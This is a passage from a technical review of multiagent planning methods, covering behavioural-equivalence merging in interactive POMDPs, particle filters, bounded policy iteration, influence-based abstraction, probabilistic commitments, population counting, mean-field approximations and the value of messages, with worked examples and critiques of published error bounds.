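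Zeng and Doshi call a set with one model for each distinct behaviour a behaviourally minimal set. They prove that replacing the full set with a minimal one leaves the subject agent's solution unchanged. The proof works backwards from the last step. With one step left, the subject agent's expected payoff depends on the other agent's models only through the action each predicts. Models that predict the same action can therefore be merged, and their probabilities added, without changing that payoff. If the result holds with n steps left, it also holds with n + 1, because equivalent models prescribe the same action now and the same behaviour after any observation. They therefore affect the world in the same way and stay equivalent at the next step, so merging them leaves the value of every action unchanged.

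To get this guarantee, the program has to solve every model on the initial list. Merging the trees also takes up to (|Ω|^(T−1))²|M|² comparisons for a plan of T steps. That is about 2.6 billion comparisons for 100 models, two observations and ten steps, but only if none of the trees' final nodes match.

### Grouping models by their next action

Minimal sets can still be large early in a long plan, when there are many different behaviours. Zeng and Doshi's second method groups "actionally equivalent" models, which prescribe the same action at the current step, whatever they prescribe later. If each model has a single best action, there are never more groups than actions (|A|), so the tiger problem, which has three actions, needs at most three groups at every step.

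The difficulty is that the members of a group can behave differently afterwards. The program therefore needs a probability for each model m′ that the group G could lead to, given the other agent's action a and observation o:

P(m′ | G, a, o) = Σ P(m | s) P(m′ | m, a, o) / Σ P(m | s).

Both sums run over the models m in the group, and s is the physical state. For example, suppose a group contains three models with probabilities 0.16, 0.23 and 0.32, and only the first leads to m′ after a growl from the left. The group then leads to m′ with probability 0.16/0.71, or about 0.23.

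Grouping is exact if this average is the same for every physical state. This holds at the first step if the subject agent's beliefs about the other agent's models do not depend on where the tiger is. At later steps, the mix of models in a group usually depends on how the other agent reached that group, including its previous group and what it heard. The program then averages over these cases, which is only an approximation.

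The approximation can make the subject agent expect behaviour that none of its models predict. In an example from Zeng and Doshi, the subject agent believes that the other agent might open the right door, listen once and then open a door again. A rational agent would not do this, because opening a door moves the tiger to a random side, and one growl raises the agent's confidence only to 0.85, short of the 0.9 it needs. But the models in which the agent listens at the second step are grouped together, including some in which it has already learned something about the tiger. Averaging over the group removes the distinction between those models and the ones in which the agent has just opened a door and has to start again.

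### Solving only some of the initial models

Both methods still require solving every model on the initial list. To reduce this work, the program can solve K models chosen at random, and then any model whose belief is more than ε from the beliefs of all K, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It gives every remaining model the policy of the nearest of the K models. This often works because models with similar beliefs usually predict the same behaviour. With ε = 0, the program solves everything and the result is exact.

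A model can still get the wrong policy. Zeng and Doshi measure the error by how much less the other agent would earn, given its true belief, by following the policy that the program has assigned to it. If R_max and R_min are that agent's largest and smallest rewards at one step, this error is at most (R_max − R_min)Tε. They bound the cumulative error over T steps by

(R_max − R_min)T²ε.

This bound holds only if the program solves any models nested further down exactly. Otherwise a small error in their predictions could completely change the other agent's behaviour, and Zeng and Doshi found no useful bound for that case. Even when the bound holds, it is informative only if ε is below 1/T (0.1 for a ten-step plan), because the other agent can't lose more than (R_max − R_min)T in total under any policy.

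The bound also gives little information about the subject agent's own payoff. At some beliefs the other agent is almost indifferent between listening and opening a door, so a wrong prediction there involves almost no loss for that agent. The same mistake can greatly reduce the subject agent's payoff. If the other agent opens a door and the tiger moves, a subject agent that was certain of the tiger's position can expect −45 from opening a door, not 10. A bound on the subject agent's loss would have to account for how such mistakes affect its own decisions, an effect Zeng and Doshi describe as hard to pin down.

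### Run times and rewards

Zeng and Doshi tested the methods on the tiger problem and on a machine-maintenance problem, in which two agents decide when to inspect or repair a shared machine. The table gives computing times for the tiger problem. The approximate methods solved only some of the initial models, with settings chosen to give solutions of similar quality.

| Depth | Steps planned | No merging | Exact merging | Skipping updates, approximate | Action groups, approximate |
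|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5.8 s | 0.47 s | 0.13 s | 0.42 s |
| 2 | 8 | out of memory | 10.5 s | 1.3 s | 1.6 s |
| 2 | 14 | out of memory | 2 h 4 min | 15 min 6 s | 15 min 15 s |
| 3 | 3 | 3 min 24 s | 11 s | 4.6 s | 3.1 s |
| 3 | 6 | out of memory | 22 min | 6 min 54 s | 3 min 3 s |
| 3 | 10 | out of memory | 2 h 48 min | 27 min 36 s | 16 min 54 s |

Merging equivalent models accounts for much of the improvement and does not change the solution. At depth 2, the approximate methods all take about the same time because the other agent's models are quick to solve. At depth 3, each of those models contains further models, so having fewer of them saves more time. An older method, which clusters models with similar beliefs, took 28 seconds for the eight-step plan at depth 2 and ran out of memory on longer plans.

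The exact merging in the table creates all the updated models and then removes duplicates. The version that skips updates also leaves some of the initial models unsolved, so the times do not show how much of the saving comes from skipping updates alone.

In a third test, a drone searched for a fugitive who was trying to reach a safe house. On a 3 × 3 grid, the drone's problem had 25 physical states, and its 30 models of the fugitive fell into 16 behavioural classes. Starting roughly between the fugitive and the safe house, the drone caught the fugitive in 65 per cent of simulated runs, and the fugitive escaped in 25 per cent.

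Action groups were much faster than skipping updates in this problem but earned noticeably less reward. For an eight-step plan on a 5 × 5 grid, which has 81 physical states, they took about 42 minutes, while skipping updates took more than 11 hours. For six-step plans they earned about 57 per cent as much reward on the smaller grid and 62 per cent on the larger. Zeng and Doshi take the rise as a sign that the method will not necessarily do worse as problems grow, but each figure comes from only 20 runs, too few to establish a trend. The loss itself is clear, but in the two simpler problems action groups reached the same reward in less time, so a designer would have to test for a loss in each new problem.

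Merging equivalent models also saves time when there are more agents. In a tiger problem with two other agents, one thought to be friendly and the other hostile, it cut the time to compute a five-step plan from 72.6 to 10.5 seconds.

### Comparing only the first steps

Policy trees grow exponentially with the length of the plan, so checking whether two of them match eventually takes too much computation. Zeng, Doshi and colleagues (2011), in *Utilizing Partial Policies for Identifying Equivalence of Behavioral Models*, proposed comparing only the first q steps. Two models count as equivalent if they prescribe the same behaviour for those steps and then lead to nearly the same beliefs. The idea is that agents with the same preferences and similar beliefs will probably behave alike from then on.

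In many problems, the depth q depends on how quickly old information becomes obsolete. If every action and observation mixes the possible states to some minimum extent γ, each step multiplies the divergence between two beliefs by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.5, a divergence of 0.8 falls to 0.1 within three steps, so a program that tolerates a divergence of 0.1 needs to compare only three steps. In the tiger problem, γ is 0 because the tiger stays where it is while the agents listen, so the designer has to choose q by hand.

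*Improved Use of Partial Policies for Identifying Behavioral Equivalence* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2012) refined the test by examining each branch separately and stopping once the beliefs on it are close enough. In a search problem like the drone's, this cut the time for an eight-step plan from 161 seconds with exact merging to 19 seconds, and it made 25-step plans possible in a little over two minutes.

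Like Zeng and Doshi, they bound the error in the other agent's predicted value. They give the limit as (R_max − R_min)(T − q) · 2ε, where ε is the tolerated divergence and q is the length of the shortest branch compared. The factor 2ε looks too small, because the proof relies on Pinsker's inequality, which gives √(2ε). For ε = 0.01, that makes the factor 0.14 instead of 0.02. The corrected bound still shrinks with ε, but much more slowly.

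### Sampling nested beliefs

All these methods start from a finite list of models, although a belief can take any value between 0 and 1. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014, first published in 2009) instead draws a fixed number of samples from the whole range of possibilities. Its interactive particle filter extends the particle filter, a standard technique for tracking a hidden state in which each sample, or particle, is a possible state of the world. In the interactive version, each particle also includes a model of the other agent, which may contain its own set of particles.

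At each step, the filter solves the model in every particle to predict the other agent's action, and draws a next state of the world. It then makes one copy of the particle for each observation the other agent could have had, and updates the belief in each copy. If that belief is itself nested, the filter calls itself to update it. Each copy gets a weight equal to the probability of the other agent's observation times the probability of what the subject agent actually observed. The filter then draws N particles at random according to these weights, which returns the number of particles to N.

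For example, suppose the subject agent has two particles, one with the tiger on the left and one with it on the right, and both model the other agent with b = 0.5. Both agents listen, and the subject agent hears a growl from the left and no creak. The two particles become four. The one with the tiger on the left and the other agent's belief updated to b = 0.85 gets a weight of 0.85 × 0.765 = 0.65, where 0.765 is the probability of what the subject agent heard. After rescaling, the two particles with the tiger on the left have a combined weight of 0.85, which matches the full calculation exactly, so only the random draw in the last step introduces an error.

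As the number of particles N increases, the filter's estimate converges to the exact belief. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also prove a bound on the error in the subject agent's own expected payoff, which the bounds on the other agent's value do not cover. In a two-step tiger problem with 100 particles, this bound was 64.7 and the largest observed loss was 5.6. With 1,000 particles, the bound fell to 41.5 and the observed loss fell to zero. The bound is loose but well below 209, the most any policy could lose.

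It applies only at depth 2. In deeper models the filter also approximates the other agent's beliefs, and a slight error in one of those beliefs can make the predicted action very different. Computation time also rises steeply with depth, because every particle contains another full set of particles. With 1,000 particles at each layer, one update in the tiger problem took a third of a second at depth 2 and nearly 12 minutes at depth 3. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz suggest using fewer particles at deeper layers, reasoning that deeply nested beliefs are less likely to affect the decision, but they did not test this.

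Sampling limits the number of models but not the number of futures that the subject agent has to plan for. In the tiger problem, the agent has three actions and six observations, so each further step multiplies the number of its possible beliefs by 18. Planning four steps ahead took 19 minutes, and planning five exhausted the computer's memory. When the planner also sampled the subject agent's future observations, planning seven steps ahead took 12 minutes.

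### A fixed number of controller nodes

Sonu and Doshi (2012), in *Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs*, stop the set from growing by replacing the other agent's models with a finite-state controller, a small machine made of nodes. Each node specifies an action, or probabilities for several actions, and which node to move to after each observation. For any belief the other agent holds, some node represents its behaviour. The subject agent therefore needs to track only the state of the world and the other agent's current node. Moves between nodes represent changes in the other agent's belief.

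The method, bounded policy iteration, starts with a very simple controller for each layer of nesting and improves the controllers repeatedly, from the deepest layer up. For every node, it computes the expected payoff of starting there in each state of the world and with the other agent at each of its nodes. It then uses a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, to find a replacement that would do better in all of these cases at once, if there is one. Because each new node replaces an old one, the controller stays the same size. The designer can add nodes when improvement stalls.

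For a single agent, every such replacement raises the controller's value or leaves it unchanged. The process can stop at a local optimum, where no single replacement helps although a better controller exists. Nesting weakens the guarantee because improving the other agent's controller changes the problem the subject agent's controller must solve, so values computed earlier no longer apply. In the experiments, the subject agent's controller settled only after the controllers below it had. Sonu and Doshi give no bound on the loss and say that the quality of the final controller is unpredictable.

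The measured results were still good. The table compares average rewards in the tiger problem with those of interactive point-based value iteration, an earlier method that plans for a selected set of beliefs and had not gone beyond depth 3.

| Depth | Bounded policy iteration: reward | Time | Earlier method: reward | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.34 | 69 s | 5.34 | 2,000 s |
| 3 | 12.48 | 1,109 s | 3.15 | 696 s |
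| 4 | 13.00 | 3,533 s | – | – |
| 5 | 13.22 | 3,232 s | – | – |

Each added layer brought a smaller gain than the one before, much as in the competitive games that de Weerd and colleagues simulated. The method also solved a money-laundering problem with 99 physical states at depth 2 in about 23 minutes, using a controller of only 12 nodes. An earlier attempt with the interactive particle filter took more than ten times as long and produced a plan for just one starting belief, whereas a controller can start from any. A drone problem on a 5 × 5 grid needed 45 nodes and more than two hours. At depth 3, both of these larger problems took well over Sonu and Doshi's two-hour limit.

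## Summarising other agents by their influence or their numbers

Merging and sampling leave the subject agent with fewer models of the other agent, but each remaining model still describes how that agent decides. Often the subject agent needs to know only the other agent's influence, meaning its effect on the variables that the subject agent's decision depends on. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, give the example of a waiter who may need to know how long a dish will take but not how the cook prepares it. In a large crowd, a count of how many agents take each action can replace models of how each agent decides.

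### A door that another robot may open

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel in as few steps as possible, counting steps spent waiting. The direct route goes through a door that only a second robot can open, and the detour takes four steps. Once the door is open, going through it takes one step. The second robot has its own battery, jobs and plans, but the first needs only two probabilities: 0.3 that the door opens during step 1, and 0.5 that it opens during step 2 if it is still shut. If the door is still shut after step 2, it never opens.

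The first robot can now work backwards. After step 2, a shut door leaves only the detour, which costs 4. At the start of step 2, waiting has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5, which is better than the detour. At the start of step 1, waiting has an expected cost of 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3.5 = 3.75, which is also better. So the robot waits for up to two steps, then takes the detour if the door is still shut.

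To decide whether to wait, the robot needs the probability that the door opens at each step, not only the total of 0.65. If the door could open only during step 2, with the same total probability, waiting from the start would cost 4.05 and the robot should take the detour at once.

Many different policies of the second robot produce the same two numbers. These policies all leave the first robot with the same problem to solve, so it can treat them alike, and they are also strategically equivalent in Lauffer and colleagues' sense.

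### What the summary must contain

Witwicki and Durfee (2010), in *Influence-Based Policy Abstraction for Weakly-Coupled Dec-POMDPs*, applied this idea to teams whose members work mostly independently. They sort the features of the world that matter to an agent into three groups. The first group contains features the agent controls itself, such as a rover's position. The second contains features no agent controls, such as the time of day. The third contains features that another agent controls and that affect what this agent can do. Other agents influence it only through this third group.

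In one example, a rover has to prepare a site before a second rover can benefit from visiting it. If the preparation can finish only at time 4, a single probability summarises everything the second rover needs to know about the first one's policy. If it can finish at any time, the second rover needs a probability for each time.

Sometimes the summary must also depend on the past. A satellite that plans routes for a rover cannot take pictures through cloud, so a rover that saw clouds in the morning should consider a planned route less likely in the afternoon. Influences can also be correlated. Suppose the satellite always plans exactly one of two routes, each with probability 0.5. A rover that treated the two as independent would calculate a 25 per cent chance of having no route, even though the satellite always plans one.

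Witwicki and Durfee prove that the summary needs to depend only on the histories of features that the agent shares with others. It doesn't grow when the other agents' private affairs become more complicated, or when more agents join without adding shared features.

Oliehoek and colleagues extended the method to a much broader class of problems, including ones where agents have different goals. With the other agents' policies fixed, it works as follows:

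1. Choose the subject agent's local variables. They must include everything that directly affects its observations and rewards.
2. Find the influence sources, which are the outside variables and other agents' actions that directly change a local variable.
3. Find a part D of the local history that makes the rest of that history useless for predicting the sources.
4. Use the other agents' policies to compute I(u | D), the probability that the sources take the values u given D.
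5. Fill in the missing transition probabilities of the local variables, and solve the result as an ordinary POMDP.

The formula for the last step is

P(x′ | x, D, a) = Σ_u P(x′ | x, a, u) I(u | D),

where x and x′ are the current and next values of the local variables that the sources affect, together with any others they depend on, and a is the subject agent's action. In the door example, x includes whether the door is open, u is what the second robot does at the door, and D is how long the door has been shut.

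An exact summary loses nothing because the rest of the world can affect the subject agent only through the sources. The agent's rewards and observations depend only on local variables, and D contains everything in the agent's history that helps predict the sources. For any policy the agent follows, the local model therefore gives every sequence of observations and rewards the same probability as the full model. Each policy has the same value in both models, so the best policy is also the same.

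This guarantee covers the subject agent's best response to the other agents' known policies. Those policies can react to what the subject agent does, but if another agent adopts a new policy, the summary has to be recomputed.

### When the summary outgrows the problem

Oliehoek and colleagues calculate how much a local model reduces the number of states for a rover that a satellite may help by sending a route. The full model includes the satellite's battery level and its whole history of actions and observations. At stage t it has 2LB(2Ω)^t states, where L is the number of places the rover can be, B is the number of battery levels, and Ω is the number of observations the satellite can make. The local model has only L(t + 2) states, because it only needs to track whether a route has arrived and, if so, when. With 100 places, 10 battery levels and 10 observations, the local model has 700 states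 at stage 5, compared with 6.4 billion for the full model.

To compute the summary, the program still has to track the satellite's possible histories and work out how likely the satellite is to send a route. This takes on the order of B(2Ω)^t operations, or 32 million in this case. Doing it once, separately from the rover's own planning, reduces the total work. If the satellite's policy is a small controller with 12 nodes, the work at each step falls to about 120 operations.

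A summary saves much less when the agent has to remember a lot to predict the influence sources. In another of their examples, two robots search a house for a lost object. The only influence source is the other robot's location, since it determines whether that robot finds the object. If neither robot has found the object yet, that is evidence about where the other has been, but what it implies depends on where the object and the first robot were at each step. The first robot's summary therefore depends on the histories of its own location, the object's location and whether the object has been found.

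With 20 rooms, the local model at stage 3 has about 4.1 × 10¹¹ states, six times as many as the full model. If the object stays still, the starting positions are known, and moves never fail, the local model shrinks to 6,400 states and the full model to 5.1 million. But building the summary then takes on the order of 1.2 million operations at stage 3 and 26 million at stage 4, where the full model has about 25 million states.

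The number of possible histories generally grows exponentially with time. A door that can open and shut repeatedly has more than a million possible histories after 20 steps, whereas one that stays open once opened has about 20. An exact summary is therefore most useful when the shared variables have short or simple histories.

### Planning for a whole team

Witwicki and Durfee used influences to plan for every member of a team at once. Several policies can have the same influence, so the team may have far fewer combinations of influences to search than combinations of policies. The agents take turns in a fixed order. The first finds every influence it could exert and the best policy that produces each one. For each of these influences, the next agent does the same, and the last agent chooses its best response. The team then keeps the combination with the highest joint value.

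An agent avoids listing every policy by looking for one whose influence falls within a given range of probabilities, starting with 0 to 1. If it finds one, it splits the range at that policy's influence and searches both parts. If it finds none, it discards the range.

Witwicki and Durfee compared this search with two methods that search over policies, using 25 random two-agent problems for each comparison. This search became much faster as they narrowed the time window for the task through which one agent influenced the other, while the other methods' running times stayed about the same. They also tested this search on ten four-agent problems that were too large for either of the other methods, and saved time by treating probabilities that were close together as equal.

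| Probability step | Joint value (optimum = 1) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.000 | 3,832 s |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 1,985 s |
| 0.05 | 0.991 | 702 s |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 209 s |
| 0.2 | 0.922 | 80 s |

A step of 0.1 made planning about 18 times as fast and reduced the plans' value by 1 per cent. The optimal plans were worth 22.7 per cent more than plans the agents made without coordinating, so the faster method kept most of the benefit of coordinating. But the agents influenced each other only in a chain, with one task of each agent affecting one task of the next. Witwicki and Durfee expect the method to be less useful for tightly coupled teams.

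### The cost of an approximate summary

When an exact summary is too large, a program can learn an approximate one. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, simulate the full problem while the subject agent acts at random, then train a neural network to predict the influence sources from the local history. They use its predictions to build the local model and solve that model exactly. For local variables that the agent can observe fully, they prove that

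loss ≤ 2h²R max ‖I(· | d) − Î(· | d)‖₁.

Here h is the number of steps, R is the largest absolute reward at one step, I is the exact influence and Î is the learned one. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The maximum is over every step and every possible history d. The proof uses known results on planning with inaccurate transition probabilities to bound the loss by the error in those probabilities. That error, in turn, is at most the error in the predicted influence.

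The bound is usually too loose to use. Suppose the parcel robot believes that the door will open during step 2 with probability 0.3, but the true probability is 0.5. The robot takes the detour immediately, so its total is 4 instead of 3.75, a loss of 0.25. The longest route takes six steps, so h = 6 and R = 1, and the differences add up to 0.4. The bound is then 28.8, although the robot could not lose more than 6 in six steps. The bound would be informative only if every prediction were within about four percentage points of the truth.

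Congeduti and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too conservative, because it assumes the worst prediction error at every step. It is also intractable for large problems, since computing it requires the exact influence and a check of every history. Their second version compares the network's predictions with observed frequencies, but it needs many samples of every history, including rare ones. The printed formula for this version omits the factor 2h²R from the sampling error. With that factor restored, a ten-step problem with two possible source values, 12 histories and rewards of at most 1 would need nearly 700,000 samples of each history to keep the sampling term below 1 with 95 per cent confidence.

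Average prediction error is more practical to measure, and it tracked the actual loss well in tests on a rover, a traffic light and a pair of firefighters. The traffic light, at one of four intersections, had to predict only whether cars would arrive from two directions. In the rover problem, the agent's policy was close to optimal after six rounds of training. But the correlations were measured across successive stages in the training of the same kind of network, so they show that more training reduced both the error and the loss. They are weaker evidence that average error would identify the better of two different predictors. The average can also be low despite a bad prediction for a history that was rare under random behaviour but becomes common once the agent follows its new policy.

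Another way to check an approximate plan is to compare it with an impossibly favourable case. Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki (2015), in *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning*, compute upper bounds on a team's value by assuming that the rest of the system exerts the most helpful influence. In the door example, this means assuming the door is certain to open during step 1, so the cost falls to 2. The plan that costs 3.75 is therefore at most 1.75 worse than the best possible plan. According to Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, such bounds showed that some plans for more than 50 agents were essentially optimal, even though the planner had largely ignored the agents' actual influence on each other. Qiu and colleagues' 2025 planner, which drops some agents from the game entirely, similarly assumes that their influence is negligible.

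### Promising an effect

So far, someone has had to work out an agent's influence from its policy. The agent could instead choose an influence and promise it. Zhang, Durfee and colleagues, in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty*, define a probabilistic commitment by a condition φ, a time τ, a probability ρ and a starting state s₀. The promiser must follow a policy π for which

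P(φ holds at time τ | π, s₀) ≥ ρ.

The promising agent can pick any policy that honours the promised probability and doesn't have to explain its choice. The recipient plans with that probability and needs no model of the promiser's rewards or beliefs.

*Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (2020) explains that recipients generally benefit from promises of earlier and more likely effects, while promisers prefer later and less likely ones because these leave them more freedom. In the door example, a promise for the end of step 1 is useful to the first robot if its probability is above 1/3. A promise for the end of step 2 needs a probability above 2/3 if the door opens only at the last moment. Cooperative agents should choose the promise that maximises the sum of their expected rewards.

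A commitment contains less information than a full influence summary. A promise that the door will be open by the end of step 2 with probability 0.65 fits both earlier patterns, but the robot should wait under one and leave under the other. If it cautiously assumes the door will open at the last moment, it takes the detour and may lose 0.25.

How much the recipient can lose depends partly on the kind of commitment. An achievement commitment promises to bring a condition about, and a maintenance commitment promises to preserve one that already holds. In *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement*, Zhang et al. prove a tighter bound on the recipient's loss for achievement than for maintenance. They also found in experiments that maintenance was harder to model well. They suggest that maintenance commitments may need more detail, which would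 leave the agents with less autonomy. In *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023) also examine the recipient's choice of interpretation, taking risk into account.

### When the promiser is unsure of its own model

After making a commitment, a promiser may learn something that gives it a reason to change its plans. For example, a seller who has promised goods to one buyer may receive a more profitable order. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the promiser assigns a probability to each of several possible reward functions and revises these probabilities as it acts.

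The commitment constrains the promiser's behaviour but doesn't guarantee the outcome. A promiser that follows a suitable policy has kept its commitment even if the door stays shut through bad luck. A stricter rule, requiring a success probability of ρ from every state the promiser reaches, would often be impossible to satisfy, because in some states no policy succeeds that often.

Zhang and colleagues compare three ways to plan under such a commitment. The first plans in advance for everything the promiser might learn, which gives the best result but generally takes too much computation. The second averages the possible rewards at the start and sticks to one policy. Their own algorithm averages the rewards again and looks for a better policy whenever the promiser's beliefs change. The new policy must match all the choices made so far and still satisfy the commitment when judged from the starting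 state. They prove that the algorithm's expected reward lies between those of the other two.

This rule has a loophole. Suppose a robot promises to open a door with probability 0.5, and will enter a left or a right corridor with equal probability. It plans to open the door only if it goes left. Once it has gone left, it could switch to a plan of opening the door only if it goes right. Judged from the start, the new plan also succeeds half the time, and it is consistent with everything the robot has done, so the rule allows it. A robot that always switched like this would never open the door. The proof that the algorithm keeps its commitments doesn't cover this case, because it averages over the policies the promiser might adopt without allowing that choice to depend on which corridor the promiser is in. Later versions close the loophole by requiring any new policy to be at least as likely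 to succeed as the old one from the promiser's current situation.

The recipient therefore has a guarantee about the promiser's conduct, as long as the promiser's model of its own actions is correct. If the promiser overestimates how often it can open the door, the recipient may see the door open less often than promised, even though the promiser is keeping its commitment in good faith.

### Counting agents instead of identifying them

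Even short summaries are a lot to combine when there are a thousand other agents. Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2015), in *Individual Planning in Agent Populations*, exploit anonymity, meaning that only the number of agents taking each action matters. In their example, police must decide where to send two riot-control troops among three protest sites. The police care how many peaceful and disruptive protesters are at each site, but not who they are. Formally, if protesters of the same kind swap actions, the reward and the probabilities of the next state and of the police's observations stay the same.

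If N agents each have m actions, there are m^N combinations of individual actions but only

(N + m − 1)! / (N! (m − 1)!)

possible sets of counts. For 1,000 agents with four actions, that is about 168 million instead of roughly 10⁶⁰². Sonu and colleagues reduce this further by ignoring actions that are irrelevant in a given situation. The reward at one site depends only on the peaceful and disruptive protesters there, so everyone else can go into a single remaining group. This leaves at most about 500,000 sets of counts. If both troops are at the site, they can calm any protest, and the counts no longer matter at all.

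The program finds the probability of each count by adding one agent at a time, so it never has to list every combination of present and absent agents. Suppose three protesters will come to a site with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. After the first, the probabilities of zero and one arrivals are 0.8 and 0.2. Adding the second gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for zero, one and two. Adding the third gives 0.04, 0.41, 0.46 and 0.09 for zero to three.

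The computation grows roughly as a power of N, the number of agents. The exponent depends on k, the largest number of relevant pairings of an action with a kind of agent in any situation. When k is small and fixed, the growth is polynomial in N, whereas computation in the original I-POMDP grows exponentially. This advantage disappears if an action's effect depends on which individual agent takes it.

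The value function computed with counts is exact when these conditions hold. In tests with two to five protesters, it gave the same expected value as the original method. The table shows the times for three-step plans.

| Protesters | Original I-POMDP | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 s | 17 s |
| 3 | 38 s | 17 s |
| 4 | 223 s | 17 s |
| 5 | 2,480 s | 18 s |

Computing a three-step plan with more than 1,000 protesters took about 4.5 hours. Counts reduce the number of joint actions but not the number of futures to plan for, so Sonu and colleagues also sampled the police's future observations to plan at this scale. The exactness result therefore does not cover these larger plans.

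The method also assumes that the protesters' models are independent of one another once the police know the physical state. Protesters who follow the same organiser would violate this assumption unless the police's model included the organiser. The police still keep a belief about each protester's model because they need it to predict the next counts, so memory grows with the number of protesters, but only linearly.

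### Replacing the crowd with its average

A mean-field approximation replaces the uncertain counts with the expected share of agents taking each action. The subject agent then plans with a single forecast for each step, however many agents there are. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that influence-based abstraction can also handle problems where only counts matter. The count becomes one of the subject agent's local variables, and the individual actions that determine it stay outside the local model.

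Suppose that N agents each go to site A independently with probability p. The share that actually goes there has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/N).

For p = 0.5, the typical error is 0.05 with 100 agents and 0.005 with 10,000, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many agents.

The effect on the subject agent depends on how its payoff varies with the share. If the payoff is linear in the share, the fluctuations cancel out on average. If it follows a smooth curve, the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The mean-field forecast can be less reliable when the outcome changes suddenly at a threshold. Suppose a protest turns violent when more than half the crowd joins in, and each person joins with probability 0.48. The mean-field forecast is that the protest stays peaceful. With 100 people, it turns violent about 31 per cent of the time, but with 10,000 it almost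 never does. If each person joins with probability 0.5, the chance of violence stays close to one half however large the crowd.

When every agent uses the forecast, it must also remain correct after they respond to it. In a crowd version of the two-site game, A is worth 4 − 3x and B is worth 3x, where x is the share of robots at A. If every robot expects x to be 0.6, A is worth 2.2 and B is worth 1.8, so they all go to A and the forecast is wrong. A mean-field equilibrium is a forecast that comes true when everyone responds to it. Here it is x = 2/3, which makes both sites worth 2. The robots then have no reason to prefer either site, so producing the right split still requires randomness or differences among the robots.

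Each robot also ignores its own effect on the share, which is 1/N. With 100 robots, this changes the value of a site by at most 0.03. The approximation would be poor if one agent had a large effect, as the police do on a protest. The subject agent should then model that agent separately and average only over the rest.

The agents should fall into a few groups whose members behave alike, with a separate forecast for each group. Their choices must also be nearly independent. If every pair of agents' choices has a correlation of c, and each agent makes a given choice with probability p, the variance of the share making that choice never falls below c × p(1 − p). For p = 0.5, a correlation of 0.01 keeps the standard deviation at 0.05 or more, so the share among a million such agents is no more predictable than the share among 100 independent ones. If a common event causes the correlation, such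 as a news report that everyone has seen, the subject agent can make a separate forecast for each version of the event.

The size of the whole population matters less than the number of agents that affect the subject agent. Suppose each robot in a crowd of a million goes to A with probability 2/3, and one robot is affected only by its four nearest neighbours. The share of those four that go to A has a standard deviation of 0.24, so the population average predicts their behaviour poorly. But the number that go to A can take only five values, from zero to four, so the robot can plan for each exactly.

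## Sending messages instead of predicting

The two robots choosing between sites A and B cannot talk, so each has had to guess where the other will go. Suppose the first robot can send one message, "I am going to A", and the second believes it. The second robot would get 1 at A and 3 at B, so it goes to B. The first robot goes to A and gets 4, compared with the 2.5 it expected under a uniform guess. The message is therefore worth sending if sending it reduces the first robot's payoff by less than 1.5.

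If the first robot tells the second what it will do, and the second believes it, the message replaces a whole branch of nested models. The first robot might otherwise need the second's payoff matrix, the matrix that the second attributes to the first, and so on. Now that the second knows what the first will do, the first needs only the second's matrix, so two layers are enough however deep the tree would have been.

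The second robot has good reason to believe the message. If the second robot goes to B, the first earns 4 by going to A as announced and 0 by going to B. A first robot that planned to go to B would avoid announcing A, because the lie would send the second robot to B too.

The message would be useless if the first robot could earn 5 at B with the second robot there to help. The first robot would then gain by announcing A and going to B, so the second robot should ignore the announcement. With the original payoffs, messages can still fail if both robots announce A at the same moment and each believes the other, because they both go to B and get nothing.

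The figure of 1.5 depends on how the first robot would have reasoned without the message. If it reasoned one layer deeper, it would expect the second robot to go to A and plan to earn 3 at B, so it would value the message at only 1. If both robots relied on the uniform guess, they would collide at A and earn 1 each, so the message would actually gain the first robot 3.

### How much a message is worth

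Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee define the value of a message M to its sender as

U(M) = U_after(Y) − U_before(X),

where X is the sender's best action given what it now expects the others to do, and Y is its best action given what it would expect after sending M. The sender picks the message with the highest value, minus any cost, and stays silent if none is worth sending. Unlike a better model of another agent, a message can change what that agent does, so here a higher expected payoff is a real gain.

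In the example of the two vehicles gathering information from points P1 and P2, trees probably hide P2 from the second vehicle. The first vehicle's expected payoff is 2 if it sends no message. If it tells the second about P2, the second will certainly drive there, and the first can observe from P1 for a payoff of 5, so the message is worth 3. If the message arrives with probability c, its value is 3.6c − 0.6 for c above 1/6. For lower c, the first vehicle would go to P2 whether or not it had sent the message, so the message is worth nothing.

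The first vehicle could instead announce "I will observe from P2". The second vehicle would then be indifferent between driving to P1 and staying put, whether or not it can see P2. The first vehicle would expect 3, so this message is worth only 1. Announcing a plan is more useful when the second vehicle already knows the terrain but not what the first will do. In another example, the first vehicle is camouflaged and the second may mistake it for a bush. Sending "I will observe from P1" is then worth 2, while sending "I am not a bush" is worth 0.5.

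Agents have a reason to ask questions when sending a message lowers the sender's payoff. *The Utility of Embedded Communications* (Durfee, Gmytrasiewicz and Rosenschein, 1994) changes the example so that the second vehicle can see P2 with probability 0.99. Telling it about P2 now raises the first vehicle's expected payoff only from 4.96 to 5. If sending a message lowers that payoff by 0.1, the first vehicle should not send one. But if the second vehicle asks what is behind the tree, the question reveals that it cannot see P2. The first vehicle's expected payoff drops to 2, and answering brings a net gain of 3 − 0.1 = 2.9. The first vehicle therefore answers out of self-interest, without any rule that obliges it to.

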